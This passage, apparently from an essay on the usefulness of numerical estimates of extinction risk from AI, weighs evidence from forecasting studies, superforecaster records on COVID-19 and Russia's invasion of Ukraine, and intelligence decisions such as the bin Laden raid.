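Many of the forecasts concerned the same events, so they were not independent. To avoid overstating the amount of evidence, the researchers averaged the scores on each question and counted each question as one observation. The table gives the median increase in Brier score, so a larger number means a greater loss of accuracy.

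| Forecasters | Median original Brier score | Official list of 2015 | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.121 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.100 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding to two or three categories clearly wastes information, and the best forecasters lose the most accuracy. Rounding to the seven well-defined phrases on the official 2015 list does much less harm, with a loss of 0.9% on a score of 0.121, or about 0.001. Analysts who use those phrases therefore have little reason from this study to switch to percentages, provided their readers know the definitions.

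Readers often do not know the official ranges for phrases such as "unlikely", as experiments by Budescu, Wintle and their colleagues showed. Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers would translate every phrase into the midpoint of its official range, so their figures leave out the further loss of accuracy when readers interpret a phrase differently.

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error look very large partly because their original errors were so small. A forecaster who gives 3% to an event that does not happen has a squared error of 0.0009. If she says 25% instead, her error is 0.0625, which is nearly 70 times as large but still only a quarter of the error she would make by saying 50%.

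The study also estimated how many categories each person could use before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use about eleven, which Kent had rejected as too many. The researchers' basic statistical model gives about 3.6 for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. That estimate may understate what ordinary forecasters can do, because small losses are harder to detect in people who have made fewer forecasts.

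After the researchers controlled for accuracy, education, numeracy and thinking style barely predicted how finely a person could divide the probability scale. People who had received an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, did somewhat better. This weakens the argument that some analysts are "poets" who are unsuited to using numbers, though it doesn't show that everyone can learn to use percentages as finely as a superforecaster.

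Most published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are low, so the results for low probabilities matter most here. When the researchers rounded superforecasters' forecasts between 0% and 14% to a single value, the median loss was 32%. For the whole group, the same rounding made Brier scores 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. Under the harsher logarithmic score, the median improvement was 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters therefore often scored better when rounding replaced their most confident answers with a cruder, more cautious number.

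Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision brought especially large gains for very rare events. His data support this much better for superforecasters than for everyone else. They also contain no forecasts like those in the XPT, because participants made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed and the finest scale in the study was whole percentages. The results therefore cannot show whether a superforecaster who says 0.38% for the year 2100 has more information than one who says 0.1% or 1%.

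The study shows that the forecasters' numbers contained information that would have been lost if they had been sorted into a few broad categories. It doesn't show that people think better when they have to choose a number, because nobody in the tournament forecast in words.

### When the numbers mislead

People misunderstand numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who was optimistic with a p(doom) of 15%. They complain that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers" and that policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. They argue that most people lack the training to deal with very small or very large numbers and instead put them into categories such as "insignificantly small".

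Khan's case is a better argument for explaining numbers than for dropping them. If she had said only that she was an optimist, many listeners would have assumed she thought the danger was tiny. Because she gave a figure of 15%, they could see how differently she and her critics use the word. It might have helped her audience to hear that 15% is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die.

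Numbers can also look more exact than they are. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting the greater danger was throwing away the judgments of the most accurate people. Alexander similarly replies that when superforecasters say 23% rather than 20%, the extra digit adds information. Researchers learned this by checking thousands of forecasts against what happened. They cannot do the same for extinction, so a forecaster who says 3% has no comparable evidence that 2% or 5% would have been worse. Giving a range, such as 1% to 10%, would reduce the false precision and still be much clearer than saying "unlikely".

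Stating a belief clearly does not make it accurate. If the 1951 estimate had given Kent's odds of 65 to 35, the State Department would have known exactly what he thought, but he would have had no better evidence about Soviet intentions. The attack never came, although one event cannot show that 65% was wrong.

Numbers make some mistakes easier to find. Suppose a forecaster gives AI extinction a chance of one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says that after such an attack she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply that the chance of an attack followed by extinction is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate for extinction by any route. If she had described all three chances as "very unlikely", nobody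 could have noticed the inconsistency.

The defenders' argument therefore gives anyone who already has an opinion about extinction from AI, whether they fear the risk or call it negligible, a good reason to state it as a number, preferably with a definition of the event and the evidence for the estimate. Well-defined phrases are adequate for many purposes, but they are least useful for very small risks. The official US list has no phrase for probabilities below 1%, and the XPT superforecasters' median is in that range.

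Kent wanted analysts to give no odds for important events whose likelihood they could not estimate. They should call such events "possible", without any modifier, so that officials would know to make contingency plans. Critics of p(doom) could reasonably put extinction from AI in this category. But Kent also pointed out that the word conveys little, since it is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, even one with three legs. A government told only that extinction is possible cannot tell whether it is likely or very unlikely, and a forecaster can help only if she has some evidence about how likely it is.

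## How forecasters did on COVID-19, the invasion of Ukraine and other surprises

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that skilled forecasters have a track record, even on events that other people call unprecedented. They point to results on hundreds of questions, and to forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both of which surprised many experts. If some people's probabilities are more accurate than chance, pundits and simple rules such as "things will stay as they are", a forecaster can be useful without many nearly identical cases to count.

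### Why one forecaster's 17% is better than another's

Scott Alexander makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten with the example of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who have won several contests. He imagines a client asking the team whether Congress will impeach President Joe Biden and getting the answer "17%". Alexander thinks the team's 17% has properties that 38% or 99.9999% would lack:

- It is well calibrated, and changing it to 20% or 83% would make it less so.
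- Prediction markets, experts and other superforecasters would independently arrive at a similar number.
- The number goes up when impeachment becomes more likely and down when it becomes less likely, by amounts that most people find reasonable.
- An oil trader who used the team's numbers would make better decisions over the long run than one who picked numbers at random.

Alexander says it is natural to call a number with these properties the chance of the event. If people object on metaphysical grounds, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead, provided they treat it exactly as they would a probability. He estimates a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

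Alexander's 20% estimate for AI does not have all the properties of Samotsvety's impeachment estimate. Calibration and the trader's profits depend on the results of many questions, and nobody has results for human extinction. Forecasts about AI can already be compared, and good forecasters do not independently agree. Alexander's 20% is more than 50 times the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The example is a good argument for trusting Samotsvety about impeachment, but Alexander needs a further argument for trusting estimates of extinction.

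Samotsvety's record is impressive, though the team compiled it itself. *Team achievements* lists Gregory Lewis's Brier score on the website Good Judgment Open as 0.226, compared with a median of 0.313. (The site adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 there, not 0.25.) Molly Hickman came eighth in the 2020 season on INFER, a forecasting site funded largely by the US government, and fourth in 2021. The page also mentions a large winning bet on the invasion of Ukraine, but a list of achievements naturally leaves out losing bets.

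### The Good Judgment Project

In his early research, Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over two decades. The average expert did barely better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project had much better results. It grew out of a series of surprises that had embarrassed the US intelligence community, according to Campbell (2015), an actuary who took part. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes IARPA's tournament, in which five research teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, most between a month and a year away. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

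The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers online and combined their forecasts. It beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat the other university teams by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams from the tournament after two years.

With thousands of participants, a few would get excellent scores by luck alone. The project could test for this because it ran for several years. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". If they had only been lucky, about 2% of them would have reached the top 2% again the next year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% did, and that the correlation between a person's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65. Some of this persistence may have come from the project putting superforecasters in teams together, which helped them improve.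 But luck cannot explain these results, and they are the best evidence that forecasting skill exists.

The project also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour of training in probability, reference classes and common biases, which improved their accuracy by about 10%. People who frequently updated their forecasts tended to do well, as did people who scored highly on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

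Some of the project's success came from how it combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. Suppose several people each say 70%, based on different evidence. Someone with all of their evidence would be more confident than any of them. One common formula replaces the average *p* with *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). If *a* is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Researchers choose *a* by finding which value would have worked best on earlier questions, so they need questions with known answers.

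Part of the project's most famous result comes from how it combined forecasts, not from the forecasters themselves. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) summarizes a review of this claim by Arb Research, a consultancy. The analysts had traded in an internal prediction market, while the project's result came from its best method of combining forecasts. When the project ran its own prediction market, it did about as well as the analysts' market. It is still remarkable that volunteers using public information could match the analysts.

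### COVID-19

Forecasts of the pandemic would have been most valuable between January and March 2020, before most governments acted. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, got an important question from this period badly wrong. Alexander recalled in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, that the company's superforecasters said on February 20 that there was only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later. The World Health Organization had counted about 76,000 cases by then, nearly all of them in China, where the outbreak was slowing. By March 20 it had counted about 234,000.

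A forecaster who says 3% should expect to be wrong about three times in a hundred, so this could have been bad luck. But the logarithmic score for that answer is −3.5, about five times the penalty for saying 50%. The forecasters seem to have given too much weight to the slowdown in China and too little to the possibility that the virus was already spreading unnoticed in other countries. A government would also have wanted their help most on this kind of question.

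In April 2020, when the pandemic was already under way, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Each person answered four questions about the effects of the virus by the end of the year, and gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

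The experts were much too confident. On average, their four ranges captured the truth 1.8 times, whereas well-calibrated people would have captured it three times. Expertise still helped, because although the experts substantially underestimated the pandemic, the public did worse, including people who had scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The researchers had not selected anyone for a good forecasting record, so the study is better evidence about experts than about superforecasters.

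Nikos Bosse and colleagues (2022) compared people with mathematical models in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Researchers and volunteers predicted cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, and the team combined their answers into a crowd forecast. The team scored forecasts by how far their ranges were from the outcome, with a penalty for ranges that were too wide. At two weeks, the crowd's error was 11% lower than a combination of many models for cases, but 26% higher for deaths.

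The difference may be because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate, while cases depend more on new restrictions and changes in behavior, which people can read about in the news. The crowd was overconfident on both, but its results on cases show that human judgment can add something even when good models exist.

Social scientists did less well at predicting how society would change during the pandemic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Igor Grossmann and colleagues in the Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports on two forecasting tournaments. In the first, 86 teams received past data on subjects such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias, and made monthly predictions for the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical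 average or assuming no change. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject they were forecasting, used simpler models and relied on past data.

Good forecasters also made mistakes later in the pandemic. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, told 80,000 Hours (2022) that he had been "repeatedly overconfident" about new waves and variants, even after looking at how variants had emerged in other diseases. Clay Graubard, co-founder of the forecasting website Global Guessing, described a similar error. His site predicted how fast the alpha variant would spread in the United States from its growth in Britain and France, without considering that another variant might compete with it.

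### Whether Russia would invade Ukraine

Metaculus' question *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* opened on December 11, 2021, and attracted 1,157 forecasters. Russia began its full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022. Metaculus later published what the crowd's forecast had been on five dates in *Ukraine Conflict* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* gives the forecast for two more dates, January 31 and February 2.

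| Date | Metaculus crowd | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| December 12 | 35% | 0.423 |
| January 18 | 52% | 0.230 |
| January 31 | 44% | 0.314 |
| February 2 | 49% | 0.260 |
| February 12 | 65% | 0.123 |
| February 19 | 75% | 0.063 |
| February 22 | 89% | 0.012 |

Metaculus describes the forecast as "steadily increasing", which is true of the five dates it chose. The forecasts from the other two dates show that the crowd became less worried in late January. This may have been reasonable, because Russia and the United States were holding talks. Graubard also lowered his estimate that month.

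Someone who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25. The Metaculus crowd's average score over the 74 days from December 12 to the invasion was 0.31 if each forecast in the table stayed the same until the next date, or 0.25 if the forecast moved in a straight line between dates. So over the whole period the crowd did no better than a constant forecast of 50%, and possibly worse. Its average from February 12 onward was much better, at about 0.09, but by then the invasion was less than two weeks away.

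Metaculus' own scoring supports this. The crowd's baseline score on the question was −6.1, slightly worse than the zero it would have received for always forecasting 50%. But its "peer score", which compares it with the individual participants, was positive at 7.6, so combining the forecasts helped.

But a coin flip is a strange standard for this question. Most countries do not invade a neighbor in a given year, and someone who started from that fact might have said 2% and scored 0.96. Any forecaster who sensibly gives an event less than 50% will score worse than a coin flip if the event happens. Suppose there were many crises like the one in December 2021, and 35% of them led to war. A forecaster who said 35% each time would average 0.2275, which is better than a coin flip. The crowd's early forecasts may have been good, but one war is not enough evidence to tell.

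The crowd gave more warning than most published experts. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* reviews what scholars, think-tank analysts and specialists on Russia wrote before the war. The great majority called a full invasion improbable ("very unlikely", in a report for the Institute for the Study of War), usually because it would harm Russia far too much. They were largely right about the harm, but they underestimated how willing the Russian leadership was to take risks and how badly it would misjudge Ukraine and the West.

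In January, De Neufville made the same mistake as the experts, despite his forecasting record. He thought an invasion made no sense for Russia and so probably would not happen. He changed his mind before the war began, when he saw preparations that would be excessive for a bluff, such as moving blood supplies and changing the rules for conscripts.

Published articles may also make experts as a group look worse than they were. In a poll of international relations scholars that opened in mid-December, 56% expected Russia to use military force against Ukraine within a year and 20% did not, with the rest unsure. The question covered operations much smaller than the actual invasion, so the 56% is not directly comparable with the Metaculus forecast. But many of these scholars did not dismiss the danger.

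Nor did the forecasters who put numbers on the question all agree:

- Graubard was at 62% around January 1, 88% at the start of February and at least 99% by February 21. Near the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on it.
- Hanania said 65% on February 2 and 95% just before the invasion.
- Alexander's own estimate was between 40% and 50% on January 31. The journalist Matthew Yglesias said 40% in January and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said 30% in February.
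- The crowd on Manifold, a market that uses play money, was at 36% on February 14 and barely reached 50% before the invasion.

Alexander thought Metaculus had done better than Good Judgment's superforecasters, but he could not tell how much of the difference was due to question wording. Good Judgment Open's *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO* (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russian forces of invading, and covered only five months. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine. The final crowd forecasts were 100% on the first and 89% on the second, but they are weak evidence of foresight because people could keep revising their forecasts until the questions closed.

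Defenders cannot use the Metaculus crowd's success on the invasion of Ukraine as evidence that a good record helps. About a week before the invasion, Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus reported that the ordinary median forecast was 79%, while a forecast that gave extra weight to people with the best records was 65%. The people with better records thought an invasion was less likely, so they did worse on this question. One question is weak evidence, though, and they may do better on most others.

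The simple rule of believing the US government would also have beaten nearly everyone. In December, US intelligence said that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. Hanania, who usually distrusts American foreign policy, credits his success partly to deciding that the intelligence was probably right this time. But the rule would have failed in 2003, when the US government wrongly said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

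### Forecasts of the war itself

A few days after the invasion, Alexander published a list of Metaculus forecasts about what would happen next. Because he chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, they are a fairer test than a forecast that became famous for being right. Four of the questions now have clear outcomes.

| Question | Metaculus crowd | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
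| Kyiv falls by April 1, 2022 | 69% | No | 0.476 |
| At least three of six large Ukrainian cities fall by June 1 | 71% | No | 0.504 |
| Russia invades another country in 2022 | 12% | No | 0.014 |
| Putin is still president in February 2023 | 71% | Yes | 0.084 |
| **Average** | | | **0.270** |

The average is slightly worse than a coin flip. Alexander also listed a question on whether 50,000 civilians would die in any one Ukrainian city. The crowd gave this an 8% chance. The death toll in Mariupol remains disputed, but if the answer was no, the list is short enough that including this question lowers the average over all five to 0.217, which is better than a coin flip.

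The errors about Ukrainian cities were part of a much wider failure. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that analysts foresaw the attack but misjudged the two armies completely and with remarkable certainty. Forecasters who rely on experts will often share their mistakes. De Neufville had thought Russia's army somewhat overrated, but mostly accepted the expert consensus because he knew too little to challenge it.

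The Metaculus crowd did respond to events. On the first day of the war it gave Kyiv as much as a 90% chance of falling, and the estimate was down to 69% when Alexander wrote about it. By March 21 it was 2%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

Alexander was puzzled that forecasts of Russian success kept drifting down a little each day, because people who expect a forecast to fall should lower it at once. He wondered whether old predictions were keeping the Metaculus average high, but the real-money market Polymarket showed the same pattern.

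A reader commenting on *Predicting a global catastrophe* (RomanS, 2022) suggests another explanation. If you roll a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, the chance of getting at least one zero starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, the chance falls to 61% after one day, 41% after five and 10% before the last roll. The forecaster has made no mistake; the chance falls because fewer rolls remain. The approaching deadline would likewise have lowered the chance that Kyiv would fall by April 1.

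Metaculus forecasters had also been slow to anticipate the sudden military collapse in Afghanistan. Hanania notes that until a week before Kabul fell in August 2021, they gave a 60% chance that the Taliban would take the city by 2026. In May, he had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2021 at 55%. The Metaculus forecast was right about the direction and more pessimistic than most foreign policy experts. But it was not much help to a government planning an evacuation, which needed a forecast for that summer.

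### Brexit, the 2016 election and what one outcome can show

Before Britain's referendum in June 2016, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a vote to leave the European Union at about 25%. Britain voted to leave. That one result doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, though many people concluded that it was. If forecasters are well calibrated, events they give a 25% chance should happen about one time in four.

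Testing a forecaster's 25% estimates takes many of them, because a single outcome is consistent with both excellent and terrible forecasting. If she has said 25% about 40 unrelated events, about ten should happen. If only four do, she has probably been giving probabilities that are too high, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see four or fewer only about 2% of the time.

A single outcome can still be strong evidence about very confident forecasts. Just before the US presidential election in November 2016, FiveThirtyEight's statistical model gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning, the New York Times's gave him 15% and HuffPost's gave him 2%. Trump's victory was about 14 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under HuffPost's, so someone who had trusted the two equally should afterwards have trusted FiveThirtyEight much more, although the result did not refute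 any of the three forecasts. FiveThirtyEight's squared error was 0.50 and HuffPost's was 0.96. Their logarithmic scores were further apart, at −1.2 and −3.9.

Missing both Brexit and Trump's victory is somewhat more worrying than missing either alone. If the events were independent, a forecaster who gave each of them 25% would expect both to happen only about 6% of the time. They were probably not independent, since polling errors or a dislike of populists could have misled people in both cases. That makes two misses in one year less surprising, but it also means a forecaster can be wrong about a whole group of questions at once.

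### Choosing cases after the fact

People usually discuss forecasts of the invasion of Ukraine because the invasion happened. RomanS calls the Metaculus forecast a success and draws lessons from it for a global catastrophe, including that people should believe prediction markets when they give such a catastrophe a high probability. Commenters objected that one success is not a track record and that he would also need to look at warnings of disasters that never came. Forecasters who predicted war in every crisis would seem very accurate if we checked only the crises that led to war.

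When Alexander graded pundits after the invasion, he similarly found that the same person could look wise on one question and foolish on another. Hanania and the Russian nationalist writer Anatoly Karlin both expected Putin to invade, but they also expected Ukrainian resistance to be weak. The military strategist Edward Luttwak correctly said that Russia did not have enough troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not try. Alexander also warns about the cartoonist Scott Adams, who looks like a genius if one considers only the 2016 election. Adams makes many wild predictions with great confidence, and some of them are bound to come true.

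The remedy is to fix the questions in advance and count all of them. IARPA did this in its tournament, and Alexander and two statisticians did it in a smaller contest for 2022, in which 508 people forecast the probabilities of 71 events, including an invasion of Ukraine. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* reports that a young data scientist in Amazon's forecasting division came first. He may well be very skilled, but anyone who beats 507 others in a single year was almost certainly lucky too, and he would have to do well again to show how much of the result was skill.

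### How new these events were

The pandemic and the invasion shocked people, but both had precedents. There were influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, about one every 25 years, so before COVID-19 a forecaster could have started from a chance of about 4% a year that a pandemic would begin. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine itself in 2014, and by December 2021 its troops were visibly gathering at the Ukrainian border.

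The forecasters still needed a lot of judgment to use these precedents. De Neufville regretted not looking at databases of past wars, but thought Ukraine's size made it very different from Russia's earlier targets. Graubard started from past cases and wondered which years to count. For about 20 years after the Cold War, the United States had no rival of equal power, and invasions may be more common when several great powers compete. The forecasters had to choose a starting frequency and then decide how far to move from it. Their successes show that people can do this well without an exact precedent, but not that they can do it with almost no precedent at all, which is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor describe for extinction from AI.

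Some of the forecasters' worst errors came from possibilities they had not considered. Graubard had not expected the United States to help Ukraine so much, and his site had overlooked a competing variant of the virus. De Neufville admired Graubard's forecast of the invasion but was uneasy about anyone being 99% sure. He thought possibilities nobody had considered could alone account for about 2% of the probability, though he said this would depend on the question. That allowance would be more than five times the XPT superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI.

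## National security decisions made with explicit probabilities

Governments have acted on subjective probabilities about events that could happen at most once, and they have done so when lives were at stake, whereas forecasters in a tournament risk only their scores. Defenders of using p(doom) in policy can cite this as a precedent. If a president may order a raid because there is perhaps a 60% chance that a terrorist lives in a certain house, it is not obvious why a legislature should ignore a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI.

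### The house in Abbottabad

In 2010, US intelligence officers followed a man they suspected had been Osama bin Laden's courier. He had told someone on the telephone that he was "with the same people as before", and he led them to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Bin Laden might have lived there, but so might another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. When officials told President Barack Obama about the compound that autumn, he asked them to look for other ways to find out who was inside. They learned more, but not enough to settle the question. By the spring of 2011 they had run out of feasible methods, and waiting longer raised the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave.

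In March, Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that they had found bin Laden. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, take their account of the meeting mainly from Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*. Other journalists describe a similar spread of answers:

- The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%.
- Most people said about 80%.
- Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%.
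- The lowest figure was 30% or 40%, depending on the account. It came from a "Red Team" of analysts whose job was to argue against the evidence.

Obama asked why people within the CIA gave such different estimates. Morell answered that they all had the same intelligence but different experience. The counterterrorism officials had recently located several targets correctly and trusted their methods. Morell had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and had become wary of circumstantial evidence.

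Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". He decided that the odds were about 50/50 and ordered the raid. In May, US forces found bin Laden in the house and killed him.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's confusion was avoidable. They compare his position to drawing a marble from one of two identical-looking urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random has a 60% chance of drawing red (½ × 40% + ½ × 80%), and should bet as if drawing from a single urn with 60% red marbles. Someone who thinks the 80% urn is twice as likely as the other should put the chance of red at 67%. By the same reasoning, any set of probabilities implies one number once the listener has decided how much weight each deserves.

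If Obama found 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally credible, he should have concluded that the chance was their average, 69%. He had good reason to discount the Red Team, who had slanted their estimate on purpose, and perhaps the team leader, who may have been too attached to years of work. Leaving out both gives 70%, which is almost the same. Obama's 50% was well below either figure. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates. Friedman thought the advisers should have offered one weighted average and said separately how confident they were in it.

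Averaging works here because everyone had seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example where it would fail. Two analysts each put the chance of a war at 5%. One then learns that a country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should probably give an estimate above 40%, not the average of 35%.

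Critics of numerical estimates also cite this raid as evidence. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, emphasizes that Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. It quotes his later remark that he had received "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's view that he was estimating the odds when he said 50/50. He may have meant only that nobody knew, but he would hardly have sent helicopters into Pakistan if he had thought the chance was 2%, so he must have had some idea of how likely it was.

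### Three kinds of confidence

Obama's advisers used one set of numbers to express both how likely it was that bin Laden was in the house and how sure they were of their own judgment. US intelligence agencies try to keep these apart by labeling each judgment as "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, but the labels are themselves ambiguous. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into three parts:

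- Reliability of available evidence is how far a judgment depends on facts about the case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study shows a tied race, or because she knows nothing about the election.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely the probability could vary without becoming implausible. Climate scientists have detailed evidence and rigorous models, but different models can still give substantially different answers.
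- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate is likely to change if the decision maker waits and pays for more research.

Analysts can state responsiveness in numbers. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the house. They might add that within a month they have a 35% chance of confirming it, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. This gives the president a strong reason to wait. He has much less reason if they expect their estimate to be between 60% and 80% at the end of the month whatever they do. In both cases the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal today's 70%, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now.

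According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, only responsiveness, of the three, changed much between the autumn of 2010 and the spring of 2011. The evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed, but there was little left to learn by waiting.

In 2007 President George W. Bush made the opposite choice in a case where the analysts were more certain. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told him that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was a nuclear reactor and "of course" part of a weapons program. But Hayden could not find the other parts of such a program, so he gave that judgment only "low confidence". Bush replied that his policy of preemptive attack required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. The reactor was also years away from producing material for a bomb, so he had time to keep watching it. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

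This case helps the critics more than the defenders. Bush had a probability close to 100% and still thought the evidence too thin to justify an attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser had argued in their earlier article that, of the three kinds of confidence, only responsiveness should affect a choice, because an expected-value calculation uses just the probability. In their later article, they concede that reliable evidence and agreement among experts also matter when a government is about to harm someone, just as a jury should not convict on a hunch, however strong. They tested the idea on 223 officials at the US National War College, who read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The probability and each kind of confidence varied at random across the descriptions, and all three kinds influenced the officials' evaluations.

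The same questions apply to a p(doom). *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that opinion varied very widely, with the middle half of the XPT AI experts' answers on extinction running from 0.25% to 12%. The evidence was mostly argument, with few facts that bear directly on extinction. The XPT's follow-up survey showed that the estimates could be highly responsive to news about when powerful AI will arrive. A policymaker who hears only the experts' median of 3% learns none of this, though a few sentences could explain it all to her.

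### The Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Ukraine

Other famous cases are less well documented. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the 1961 report that gave the Bay of Pigs invasion "a fair chance", said he had expected people to understand this as "not too good". President Kennedy took it as encouragement. The story comes from Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion, so it depends on what people remembered or chose to say long after a humiliating defeat. Gray had an obvious reason to remember being pessimistic. If the story is true, Kennedy decided without hearing the planners' figure of 30%, so it illustrates the harm of leaving a probability out rather than a government's use of one.

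After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy said he had thought the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war was "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to a memoir his adviser Theodore Sorensen published three years later. The remark is good evidence that Kennedy was badly frightened, but it does little to show that a probability guided his choice of a naval blockade over an air strike. Nobody can say whether a third was too high. People also often quote the figure as the chance of nuclear war, but Sorensen wrote more broadly of the Soviet Union going to war.

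In the autumn of 2022 the US government feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that the White House eventually put the chance at 50%, after earlier estimates of 5% and 10%. David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the 50% applied only if Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines in the south and threatened to retake Crimea. Both journalists relied on officials' accounts of classified assessments. An unconditional 50% would have been far more alarming than a conditional one. If Sanger is right, the estimate cannot be scored, because Ukraine never reached Crimea.

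The 2022 estimate is in some ways the closest of these cases to a forecast of AI catastrophe. It concerned a future disaster without a close precedent, it depended on conditions that might never arise, and nobody can check the number. US officials took it seriously enough to warn Russia repeatedly.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Famous decisions are a poor sample for judging how well governments estimate probabilities. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied a much larger sample of less dramatic forecasts, made for the Canadian government by 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached a number to most of their forecasts, choosing from nine values between 0 and 10 out of 10. One typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war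 within six months.

Two outside experts determined what had happened in each case. The researchers set aside about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague for a clear answer, and 1,514 remained after some smaller exclusions. The analysts had been on the right side of 50% in 94% of these. Their average Brier score was 0.074, while giving the overall frequency of the predicted events as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts' score was nearly as good, at 0.090, when the researchers counted all the ambiguous outcomes as partly right.

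The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident. They said 75% or 90% when they could have said closer to 100%. They were more cautious about difficult questions and about those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this comes from having to defend each judgment to managers and skeptical readers. In a 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes translated 2,013 forecasts from words into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

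This is strong evidence that professionals can put useful probabilities on political events, but it supports the precedent less than it seems to. The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, and the analysts' readers in government never saw them. All the forecasts covered periods of about a year or less. The smallest probability above zero that an analyst could choose was 1 in 10, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell 1% from one in a million.

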